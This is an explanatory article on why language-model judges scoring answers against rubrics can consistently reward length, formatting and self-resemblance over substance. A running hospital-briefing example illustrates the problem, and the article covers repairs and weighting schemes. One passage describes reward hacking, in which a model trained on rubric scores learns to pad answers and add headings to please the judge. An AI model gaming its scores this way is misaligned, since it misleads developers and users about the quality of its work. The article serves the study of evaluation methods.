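# Why automated rubric scoring can consistently reward the wrong behaviour, and how reviewer reliability checks guard against it

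## What rubric scoring measures, and what consistent scores do not show

Rubric scoring means grading free-form answers, such as a legal memo or a medical explanation, against a written list of criteria called a rubric. In the evaluation of AI systems, a language model, called the judge, usually applies the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that the method comes from education and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric calls for one overall verdict, an analytic rubric for a separate score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric for a yes or no on each of many small statements.

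Developers turned to rubrics because many useful questions have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check advice on a merger, and the people who can are slow and expensive. An automated judge can score thousands of such answers overnight, and a second run mostly returns the same scores. This consistency does not show that the scores are right. A judge that gives higher scores to long, well-organised answers will do so on every run, even when those answers would lead a reader to the wrong decision.

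### How an answer becomes a number

Someone first writes a prompt and a rubric for it. For *PRBench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. One task is to explain how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without selling assets in a hurry. Its criteria include giving the correct formula for the ratio, listing at least three numerical warning triggers, and explaining how to swap weaker collateral for stronger.

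Each criterion has a weight, which in PRBench is a nonzero whole number from −10 to +10. The ratio formula and the warning triggers are worth 10 points each, and the collateral swap is worth 7. A negative weight marks a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The model under test then writes its answer, the judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula turns those verdicts into a total.

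Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula in this form:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. To compute the score, we add the weights of the wanted properties the answer has to the absolute values of the weights of the faults it avoids, then divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

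A rubric might have three wanted properties, worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and one fault, worth −5. An answer with the first and third properties and without the fault scores (10 + 3 + 5) / 25 = 0.72. The same answer with the fault scores 13 / 25 = 0.52.

Another common formula subtracts a penalty for each fault and divides by the positive weights alone. PRBench uses it for its main score, as does *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source program for running such evaluations. Under this formula, the same answer scores 13 / 20 = 0.65 without the fault and 8 / 20 = 0.40 with it. The choice of formula matters most for low scores. A blank answer contains no faults, so it scores 0.20 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

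Some rubrics allow more than a yes or no on each criterion. On some dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full credit if an answer meets a criterion, half if it partly meets it, none if it omits the matter, and minus half if it gets it wrong. One model's answer met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5 out of 7, or 35.71 out of 100. Penalising errors more than omissions builds a medical judgment into the score.

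These are all examples of pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one answer by itself. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A pairwise judge doesn't need to apply a scale consistently across answers, but its choice doesn't show how good either answer is, because it picks a winner even when both are very bad. Near-ties are also a problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to its judges 50 times and found that a forced choice between two answers can make them appear to differ in quality when they do not.

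### Where the scores go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of rubric scoring. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tests AI agents on building financial models. Its judge scores their work against expert-written rubrics, using tools to read spreadsheets and look up company filings. *LifeSearch* (2026) scores research agents' reports against weighted pass-or-fail criteria, and averages the results so that each task counts equally however many criteria it has.

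Legal benchmarks have moved towards a harsher rule, under which an agent completes a task only if it passes every criterion. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses this rule, released by the legal AI company Harvey with more than 75,000 criteria. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra write that a report to a deal team that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missing risk may change the price or surface after closing. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) adopted all-pass grading independently and validated its judge against expert attorneys before scoring anything.

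Developers also use the same totals to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training shifts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Mahmoud and colleagues study the case where the reward is the rubric total, on medical and scientific questions. Grupen and colleagues expect developers to use their legal verdicts in training in the same way, and also offer their benchmark to law firms as a guide to which work to give to agents and which to keep with lawyers. When a score serves both purposes, an error in it can affect both how a model is trained and whether people decide to rely on it.

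### A scale that always reads heavy

Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too much. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it several times and sees 72.3, 71.6, 72.1 and 72.0. The small differences between the readings are random error, which anyone can see by repeating the measurement. The two extra kilograms are systematic error. They are in every reading, so comparing the readings with one another cannot reveal them. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when the measurement is repeated.

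A little algebra shows what repetition buys. If the scale has a constant bias $b$ and random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of $n$ readings is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

If a scale has a bias of 2 kilograms and a standard deviation of half a kilogram, one reading is typically off by 2.06 kilograms, and the average of a hundred readings by 2.00. Averaging removes nearly all the random error but leaves the bias, so the owner becomes more confident of the wrong weight. The owner can find the bias only by comparing the scale with something outside it, such as a known weight.

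Reliability is the extent to which scores repeat across runs of the same judge, rewordings of its instructions, or different reviewers. Validity concerns what the scores mean. The shared standards of American educational and psychological testing bodies, quoted in Shepard (2016), define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". Because this definition ties validity to a use, the same scores can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write that random error undermines reliability and systematic error undermines validity. They argue that research on language-model judges has mostly examined random error.

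Judges can be highly repeatable. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long tasks, the judge graded 556 criteria three times and gave the same verdict all three times on 553 of them. A judge that was wrong on about a third of the criteria could have produced the same figure if it made the same errors each time. The better evidence that this judge is accurate comes from a separate comparison with people, in which it matched human reference labels on 96.86% of 732 criteria. It disagreed with people on 3.14% of criteria, nearly six times the 0.54% on which its own verdicts varied, though both shares are small.

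Consistent scores can still be far from human ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine of the judges reached a conventional threshold for repeatability with a single grading, and the other three needed two. Yet on average, the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe scored them 189 points below it. Sunkavalli notes that repeating the grading makes a judge's score more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

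The usual check, correlation with human scores, would have missed this spread in severity, because a constant shift in a judge's scores does not change the correlation. All twelve judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56. Whether the shift does harm depends on how the scores are used. Sunkavalli could not show that severity changed which judges came out best in a ranking. With a pass mark of 600, however, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on one severe judge's scores.

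The human scores for these student essays came from online correction platforms with no record of who gave them, so the reference is uncertain. The same kind of gap also appears with AI answers. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply one set of rubrics to the same research reports by OpenAI's DeepResearch system. One judge gave the system an average of 0.62 and the other 0.77. Both ranked it second of three systems, but the gap between it and the leader was statistically significant in only one judge's scores.

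A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone still ranks people correctly by weight, but one that adds two kilograms only to tall people can rank them in the wrong order. A judge that gives extra credit for length or headings makes the second kind of error, because the extra credit depends on a surface feature, meaning a property of the answer that can change while the substance stays the same. Such a judge can rank the worse answer first on every run.

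### Two briefings for a hospital manager

A hospital's emergency department is full, and its manager must decide whether to divert incoming ambulances to other hospitals. Suppose diverting them is right. Two AI systems each write a briefing.

Briefing A is short. It recommends diverting the ambulances and gives the reason. Briefing B is long and has every heading a manager might expect: a summary, background, current capacity, options, risks, a communication plan and next steps. It recommends that the hospital keep accepting ambulances.

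An evaluation of the briefings needs a target quality to measure. Testing specialists call this a "construct". The testing standards published by the American Psychological Association (APA) and two partner bodies define a construct as the concept or characteristic a test should measure. The sensible target here is decision usefulness, meaning how far an answer helps its reader choose the right action. Accountants use the same phrase for financial reports that help investors and lenders decide where to put their money. By that standard A is the better briefing, and B is worse than no briefing if the manager would otherwise have diverted the ambulances.

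A rubric for hospital briefings could easily measure something other than quality, such as how complete a briefing looks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies test validity theory to language-model benchmarks, distinguishes face validity, which means that a test looks like a reasonable test of a quality, from content validity, which means that its tasks cover every important part of that quality. A rubric that checks for capacity figures, options and risks has high face validity, but it lacks content validity if no criterion depends on the recommendation being right. Requiring a briefing to pass every criterion does not help, because Briefing B can do so.

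Error can enter at three points. First, the judge may misread the answer. For example, Briefing B lists diversion as an option, and a careless judge might count that as a recommendation. A better judge makes this kind of error less often. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On science questions, one of the weaker candidates agreed with the vote on 75.8% of criteria, and a stronger candidate agreed on 92.1%.

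A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, because it applies the faulty criteria more accurately. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had experts criticise 85 rubrics and sorted their complaints into eight recurring faults. One is the lack of a criterion for something the prompt plainly requires, as when a hospital rubric doesn't score the recommendation.

The model that writes the answers may also adapt to the score. If training rewards every heading, the model learns to add headings, and briefings like B become more common. This is reward hacking, in which the training score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes it as a model learning to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it. Unlike the other two errors, reward hacking changes the answers, so a judge that graded accurately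 before training may grade the later answers badly.

Several checks can guard against these errors, and each compares the score with something different. Reviewer agreement compares scores from several people or models on the same briefings. This exposes vague criteria and erratic judges, but not a preference for B that all the reviewers share. Expert comparison checks the judge's verdicts against those of, say, an experienced emergency physician, and is only as good as that physician's labels. Statistical correction estimates the judge's average error from a small expert-labelled sample, then adjusts the scores of the many answers no expert has read.

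Controlled test answers change one thing at a time. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), the verdict should change when someone reverses Briefing B's recommendation, but not when someone removes its headings. Tests against real outcomes check whether managers who read high-scoring briefings make better decisions. They therefore test the score's operational validity, meaning whether it is accurate enough for the decision it will serve.

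## How language-model judges come to reward length, format and tone

A judge can score Briefing B above Briefing A even if the rubric never mentions length or headings. Suppose one criterion for the hospital briefings is "explains the main risk of the recommended action". The judge has to read the criterion, search the briefing for evidence, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and add its verdict to the total. At each step, it can rely on surface features instead of substance.

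The criterion doesn't define which risk is the main one or how much explanation is enough, so the judge decides both using its own idea of a good briefing. The criterion's wording may also hint at the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether rubric text gives such hints independently of the answer. According to *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), judges that rely on a rubric also tend to overlook qualities it does not list.

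A judge looking for evidence that a briefing covers risk can find it easily in Briefing B, which has a section headed "Risks". Briefing A may state the risk in half a sentence, inside its reason for diverting. Most judges don't show how they searched for evidence. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, makes the search a separate step in grading school work. One model extracts the passages the rubric asks for, and another assigns the score. In the paper's example, a student suggests two improvements to an experiment on stretching plastic: stating the type of plastic and stating the weight on each clamp. The first model recorded a valid conclusion but only the suggestion about weight, and the answer got 2 points out of 3. Whether or not 2 is the right score, a teacher can see which suggestion counted and which did not.

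The judge must then decide whether what it found is enough. Under "Risks", Briefing B might include a professional-sounding statement that every option carries operational risks that managers should monitor, without explaining any of them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. Judges can also miss padding even when a criterion covers it directly. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge classify the length of chatbot answers, and it caught 70% of those labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so these figures show only how one judge performed on artificial material.

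Small errors on individual criteria add up in the total score. Suppose two answers each meet 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria. The judge wrongly passes 10% of the unmet criteria in the short answer and 30% in the long one, which contains more text that looks relevant. On average, the short answer scores 12.8 / 20 = 0.64 and the long one scores 14.4 / 20 = 0.72. The long answer leads by 0.08, even though no single verdict looks outrageous.

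### Essay scoring before language models

Testing companies faced this problem long before language models. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine essay-scoring programs with human graders on eight sets of school essays. The programs agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. The programs relied heavily on measurable features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features tend to accompany good writing, so measuring them gave sensible scores.

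Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program called BABEL to show what happens when an essay has the features without the substance. Released in 2014, BABEL takes up to three keywords and writes a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, replied that a human also scores each GRE essay, and its researchers later built a filter for BABEL's output.

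The reply is a reasonable defence of that exam, but it does not carry over to an automated benchmark, where nobody reads most of the answers. A filter that detects BABEL essays will also miss some other kinds of padding. Language-model judges detect nonsense much better than the old programs did, but they have more trouble with sensible text that has been made to look more thorough than it is.

### Where the preferences may come from

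One proposed cause is training on human preferences. Developers show people pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which one people choose, and then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose longer answers more often, the reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues in which reward models scored longer answers higher even when the extra text did not make the answers more helpful. Chat models used as judges have usually been trained this way, so they may also score longer answers higher.

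This evidence is indirect, since a reward model is not the same as a judge. The same paper also describes a rival explanation, that long answers win mainly because they contain more information. Rewarding information is part of a judge's job, but GPT-4 judges also preferred long answers that were wrong, and extra information does not justify that preference.

Another suspected cause is familiarity. A language model tends to assign a high probability to text that resembles its own writing. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when the model finds the text predictable. A judge that treats predictable text as good would favour its own answers and those of models that write like it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that supports this link. However, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language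 Models*, found that a judge's preference for its own answers was more closely associated with its ability to recognise them, and with their length, than with perplexity. Some of what looks like favouritism may therefore be a preference for long answers in a judge that writes long answers itself.

A good impression on one criterion can also raise scores on others. Psychologists have called this the halo effect since Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. A briefing with clear headings deserves credit for organisation, but a halo effect also raises its score for accuracy. Sunkavalli measured this in the twelve essay judges by taking the correlation between scores for different traits and removing the part due to overall essay quality. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, about the level of the human graders with the strongest halo effect.

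These halo figures depend on which graders the statistical model includes. The same human graders scored between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to humans alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included language-model judges. Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures from different studies can't be compared, and applies the same warning to the study's own planned comparison. A related fault is easier to isolate. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change when the answer stays the same but the other criteria marked alongside it are different.

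Finally, a judge may not know whether a claim is true. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. They compared each judge's grades with the analysts' labels, separately for questions the judge could and could not answer itself.

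Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 and 0.21. One weaker judge, Yi 1.5 34B, did about equally badly on both. Overall agreement can hide this weakness because a strong judge answers most questions correctly and its failures are concentrated on the hardest ones.

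The experiment shows that judges lose accuracy when they can't answer the question themselves, but it doesn't show what they base their judgments on instead. Presentation is an obvious candidate, because a judge that can't determine whether a hospital should divert ambulances can still detect that a briefing has a section on risks.

### Measuring each bias

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their extra content deserves. Format bias is the same kind of preference for headings, lists and bold text. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, usually first or second of two. A clean way to measure all three is to build pairs in which neither answer is better, so that a fair judge should declare a tie. The bias score is then

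$$b = P(\text{prefers the target}) - P(\text{prefers the other})$$

where the target is the longer answer, the formatted answer or the answer shown first. If a judge picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the shorter in 20%, and calls the rest ties, its length bias is +0.40.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five judges with 50 pairs for each bias. The length pairs set an answer against an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The format pairs gave the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings and lists, and the judges saw these pairs in both orders. For position, the two answers were identical. The length and format scores were:

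| Judge | Length bias | Format bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, although earlier studies had treated it as a major problem. Format bias was larger than length bias for four of the five judges. With 50 pairs, sampling error alone can move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's apparent bias toward short answers may be due to chance, but the large format scores cannot be.

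A preference for markdown would be fair if markdown is easier to read, so Soumik had two people choose between the versions in 30 of the format pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to show what people in general prefer, but the gap is wide. It is less clear how far these figures apply to rubric scoring. Soumik's judges compared two answers directly, while a judge checking one answer against a specific criterion has no plainer version to compare it with.

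Self-preference bias needs a different measure. A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good, so comparing the scores it gives itself with the scores it gives others mixes up bias and quality, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. The remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with correct ones. Pombal and colleagues look only at criteria that an answer fails, and ask how often the judge passes them anyway:

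$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong passes on the judge's own answers}}{\text{wrong passes on unrelated models' answers}}$$

The ratio compares two rates. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of failed criteria in its own answers and 8% in other models' answers, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both.

For criteria with known verdicts, Pombal and colleagues used 5,685 tests of computer code, covering 177 programming problems, because running the code gives the right answer. They asked twelve models whether each piece of code would pass. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was 1.78 and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its errors were rare but fell heavily on its own code. Better models also make mistakes that are harder to spot, which could produce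 a high ratio without any favouritism. When the researchers grouped the answers by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest.

Judges' bias toward their own answers was smaller and more mixed on medical questions. No program can supply the correct verdicts for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overscored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B did so by nearly 11. Llama judges showed no preference for their own answers. A few points can change the order of leading models. These figures probably understate the bias, because the majority vote includes models related to most of those being tested.

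Tone is harder to test than formatting because making an answer sound more confident usually changes what it claims, whereas adding headings need not. "Diverting may help" and "diverting will help", for example, are different advice. Krumdick and colleagues list tone, along with length and order, among the properties that earlier studies found to influence judges strongly. The HealthBench results also hint at an effect of tone, since self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that penalise a fault. A judge has more room to use its own manner as the standard when a criterion is "shows empathy" than when it is "gives the correct dose".

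### Why length bias looks small in one study and large in another

Each of Soumik's length pairs consists of an answer and the same answer with one change. Many other studies instead take the answers that models happen to give and measure whether the longer ones win more often. The two methods can give very different results for the same judge.

A judge's surface preferences matter most when the answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge always chooses correctly when one answer is clearly better, but in near-ties has the length bias of +0.44 that Soumik measured for Llama. If near-ties make up 20% of comparisons and length is unrelated to quality in the rest, the length bias over the whole set is 0.2 × 0.44, or about 0.09. *AudioJudge* (2025) found this pattern in models that judge spoken answers. Every judge preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal, but this barely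 changed the ranking of models, because such pairs were only about a fifth of the data and the preference did not help any particular model.

Pooling different tasks can hide a judge's bias toward length. Longer answers tend to be better when the request is for a detailed plan and worse when it is a yes-or-no question. A study that combines the two may find almost no correlation between length and score, even if padding raises the score on both. It is just as easy to infer bias where there is none, because a fair judge will produce a strong correlation with length when longer answers cover more of what the reader needs.

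Soumik also tested whether judges prefer a longer answer when the extra text is useful. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other broke off partway. All five judges usually preferred the complete one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. A judge should ignore text that adds nothing, but one that ignored length altogether would not necessarily be better.

The choice of method may explain much of the gap between Soumik's figures and those of *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which found length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges but warns against generalising from its one setting. Newer models may also be less affected by length. The pooled figure may be more relevant for ranking models that write at similar lengths. The controlled figure is more relevant when a developer can make every answer longer, because it estimates how much the extra length will raise the score.

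### Repairs and their measured effects

The usual fix for position bias is to run the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if its choice changes. Soumik tested this on 400 comparisons that people had already labelled. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement with the human labels rose by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. Position bias was already close to zero, so some of the gain may have come from turning inconsistent choices into ties. When Soumik combined swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, agreement rose by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and both gains remained significant after the correction.

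Swapping the order of two briefings doesn't correct for format, because a judge that prefers headings will choose the briefing with headings in both orders. Order can also affect rubric scoring when a criterion offers several grades, because the judge may favour whichever grade comes first. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the grades to prevent this. When they turned shuffling off, accuracy changed by −0.4, −4.3 and +4.6 percentage points for three judges, but they ran each setting only once, so the results do not show whether shuffling helps in general.

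Length can also be removed by regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, adopted this in 2024. Leaving out a term for how hard each instruction is, the method estimates the probability of a win as

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + \beta d)}}$$

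where $q$ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length, and $\beta$ is the judge's estimated response to length. The benchmark then sets $d$ to zero and reports the win rate that remains. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so $q = 0$, but writes longer answers, with $\beta d = 0.5$. Its raw win rate is 62%, and its corrected win rate is 50%.

Yann Dubois and colleagues designed the correction and tested it by telling one model to be either concise or verbose. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose, while its corrected rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Later in 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators began adjusting their rankings for length and for the number of headings,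 lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. People cast those votes, so a judge trained to imitate human choices could have learned the same preferences from them.

The regression cannot separate useful length from padding. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more of the problem, the correction removes credit the model earned. Holding length constant is therefore better for detecting a model that wins by padding than for measuring how useful answers are for making decisions.

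Reference answers help with a different weakness, a judge not knowing the correct answer. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o correct answers written by a person, its agreement with the human labels rose from 0.21 to 0.67 on questions it could not answer itself, but only from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions it could. A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.63 overall with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 with none and 0.52 with references it had written itself.

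The reference answer has to be correct. When GPT-4o graded with subtly wrong references, its agreement with people fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 on the same questions with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong or inconsistent references for 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions they took from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. A judge that writes its own references also favours its own answers more, because the references repeat the mistakes in those answers.

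*Curse of Knowledge* warns that judges given a correct reference answer may favour responses that resemble it on the surface, in structure and key words, and may penalise valid solutions that take another route. This matters more for a hospital briefing, which could justify diversion in several ways, than for a sum. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with conflicting ones and found that judges often ignored them and graded from prior knowledge. This helps when the reference is wrong, but it also means that a correct reference does not guarantee a correct verdict.

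To limit halo effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the common advice to have the judge mark one criterion at a time. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges worked this way than when they saw the whole rubric, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. Taking the majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

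The most elaborate fix requires the judge to support each verdict with evidence. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present their system, RULERS, in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. RULERS first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, used for every text, with rules for what counts as evidence. The judge then marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites passages from the text as evidence. A program checks these passages against the rules. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

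For each quality in the rubric, RULERS adds up the marks and divides the total by the maximum possible. If four items receive 2, 1, 0 and 2, the result is 5/8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4.

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on student essays, summaries, English learners' writing and text generated from data. They measured agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. On one set of essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement was 0.71 with RULERS, compared with 0.46 when the judge was simply asked for a score. Fitting the simple scores to the same 200 examples raised agreement only to 0.54, so the final conversion alone did not produce the gain. On summaries, however, another checklist method did better than RULERS with both Llama judges.

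The evidence requirement accounts for little of this. When Hong and colleagues removed it and kept the rest, agreement fell by between 0.02 and 0.05, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Removing either of the other stages reduced agreement more on all four datasets. Quotes still let a reviewer look up the passage behind a disputed verdict, but a passage can be in the text without satisfying the criterion. Briefing B does contain a sentence about risks, and a judge can quote it accurately and still be wrong to give it credit. Fitting the scores to human ones does not correct a preference for length if the human graders also liked long answers. Hong and colleagues' main experiments tested agreement with people and stability when the rubric's wording or order changed. They did not test whether padding or extra headings still raised the score.

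## How a rubric can ask for the wrong thing

A judge that makes none of the errors described so far can still score the worse briefing higher, because the rubric may give points for the wrong things.

### The briefings under a perfect judge

Here is a plausible rubric for the hospital briefings, with the verdicts of a perfect judge:

| Criterion | Weight | Briefing A | Briefing B |
|---|---|---|---|
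| States a recommendation | 3 | met | met |
| Lists the options | 2 | not met | met |
| Lists the risks | 2 | not met | met |
| Cites figures | 2 | met | met |
| Has a headed summary | 1 | not met | met |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **10** |

Briefing A recommends diverting ambulances and cites the share of beds in use as its reason. It mentions one risk in passing but doesn't list risks, and it scores 0.5. Briefing B cites the same figure among several others, recommends accepting more ambulances anyway, and scores 1. All five criteria are presence criteria, meaning that an answer earns credit for containing something, whether or not its recommendation is right.

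The author might notice this and add a sixth criterion, "the figures support the recommendation", worth 3 points. Only Briefing A meets it, so Briefing A now scores 8/13 (0.62) and Briefing B scores 10/13 (0.77). The wrong briefing still wins, even though the rubric now includes the point that matters most to the manager and the judge scores that criterion correctly.

If the new criterion has weight $w$, the scores are

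$$S_A = \frac{5+w}{10+w}, \qquad S_B = \frac{10}{10+w}$$

so Briefing A wins only if $w$ is greater than 5. That is the combined weight of the options, the risks and the summary, which Briefing B has and Briefing A lacks. Turning the new criterion into a penalty for unsupported recommendations doesn't help. The penalty also has to exceed 5 points, under either of the scoring formulas introduced earlier.

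A more thorough rubric can make this worse. Suppose the author also gives 2 points each for background, a communication plan and next steps. Briefing B has all three and Briefing A has none, so the criterion about the figures now needs a weight above 11. Each addition looks reasonable, but together they reduce the share of the score that depends on the quality of the advice.

When a rubric adds up points, an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost points by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. This can happen whatever the rubric writer intended the weights to mean. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, tells rubric writers to give +3 to a criterion without which an answer is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", but when points are added up, meeting a +2 criterion and a +1 criterion earns just as much.

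Adding up points also ignores how criteria depend on one another. Chen and colleagues describe work showing that a flat sum gives false credit when one criterion matters only if another holds. For example, Briefing B earns 2 points for citing figures, although those figures are a reason to reject its advice.

### Weights and pass conditions

One remedy is to give the important criteria much more weight. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, sorts 129 criteria into four levels of importance. Within a category, failing one criterion at the top level lowers the score more than failing up to five that are merely important. Even so, the heaviest criterion, the accuracy of the final calculation, accounts for only 10.36% of the total weight when all the criteria apply. A workbook with the wrong final result could in principle score almost 90%, although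 a real one would probably fail related checks as well.

Changing the weights also cannot make up for a missing criterion. With the original five criteria, no set of positive weights puts Briefing A ahead, because Briefing B meets every criterion that Briefing A meets. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested different weightings on the same criteria and judge's verdicts. Neither a new weighting scheme nor adding up the scores in a hierarchy consistently improved the results, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more.

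A pass condition works differently. The score becomes

$$S = G \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}$$

where $G$ is 1 if the answer meets every essential criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If "the figures support the recommendation" is a condition and the other five criteria keep their weights, Briefing A scores 0.5 and Briefing B scores 0. No amount of extra material can change that.

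Some benchmarks already do this. In one task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent plans the path of a cutting machine and scores zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, however close the finished shape is to the target. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but it keeps its points if it only partly meets one.

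Some legal benchmarks pass a response only if it meets every criterion. Under that rule, both briefings fail, and Briefing A would still fail if it listed the options and risks, because it has no headed summary. The rule stops Briefing B from winning but doesn't show which briefing is better, so the rubric's author still has to decide which criteria are essential.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines the compromise of grouping criteria that must all hold and scoring each group as one item. Suppose the recommendation, the figures and the link between them form one group worth 8 points. Briefing A, the better one, then scores 8/13, while Briefing B scores 5/13 rather than zero.

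Pass conditions make the judge's errors affect scores more. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the essential criteria that answers meet, and a rubric has four essential criteria. If the errors are independent, about 19% of the answers that deserve to pass will score zero, because $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$. In an additive rubric, each of those errors would lower the score by only a few points. Pass conditions therefore work best for criteria that a judge or a program can check reliably, such as whether a machine tool collides with something.

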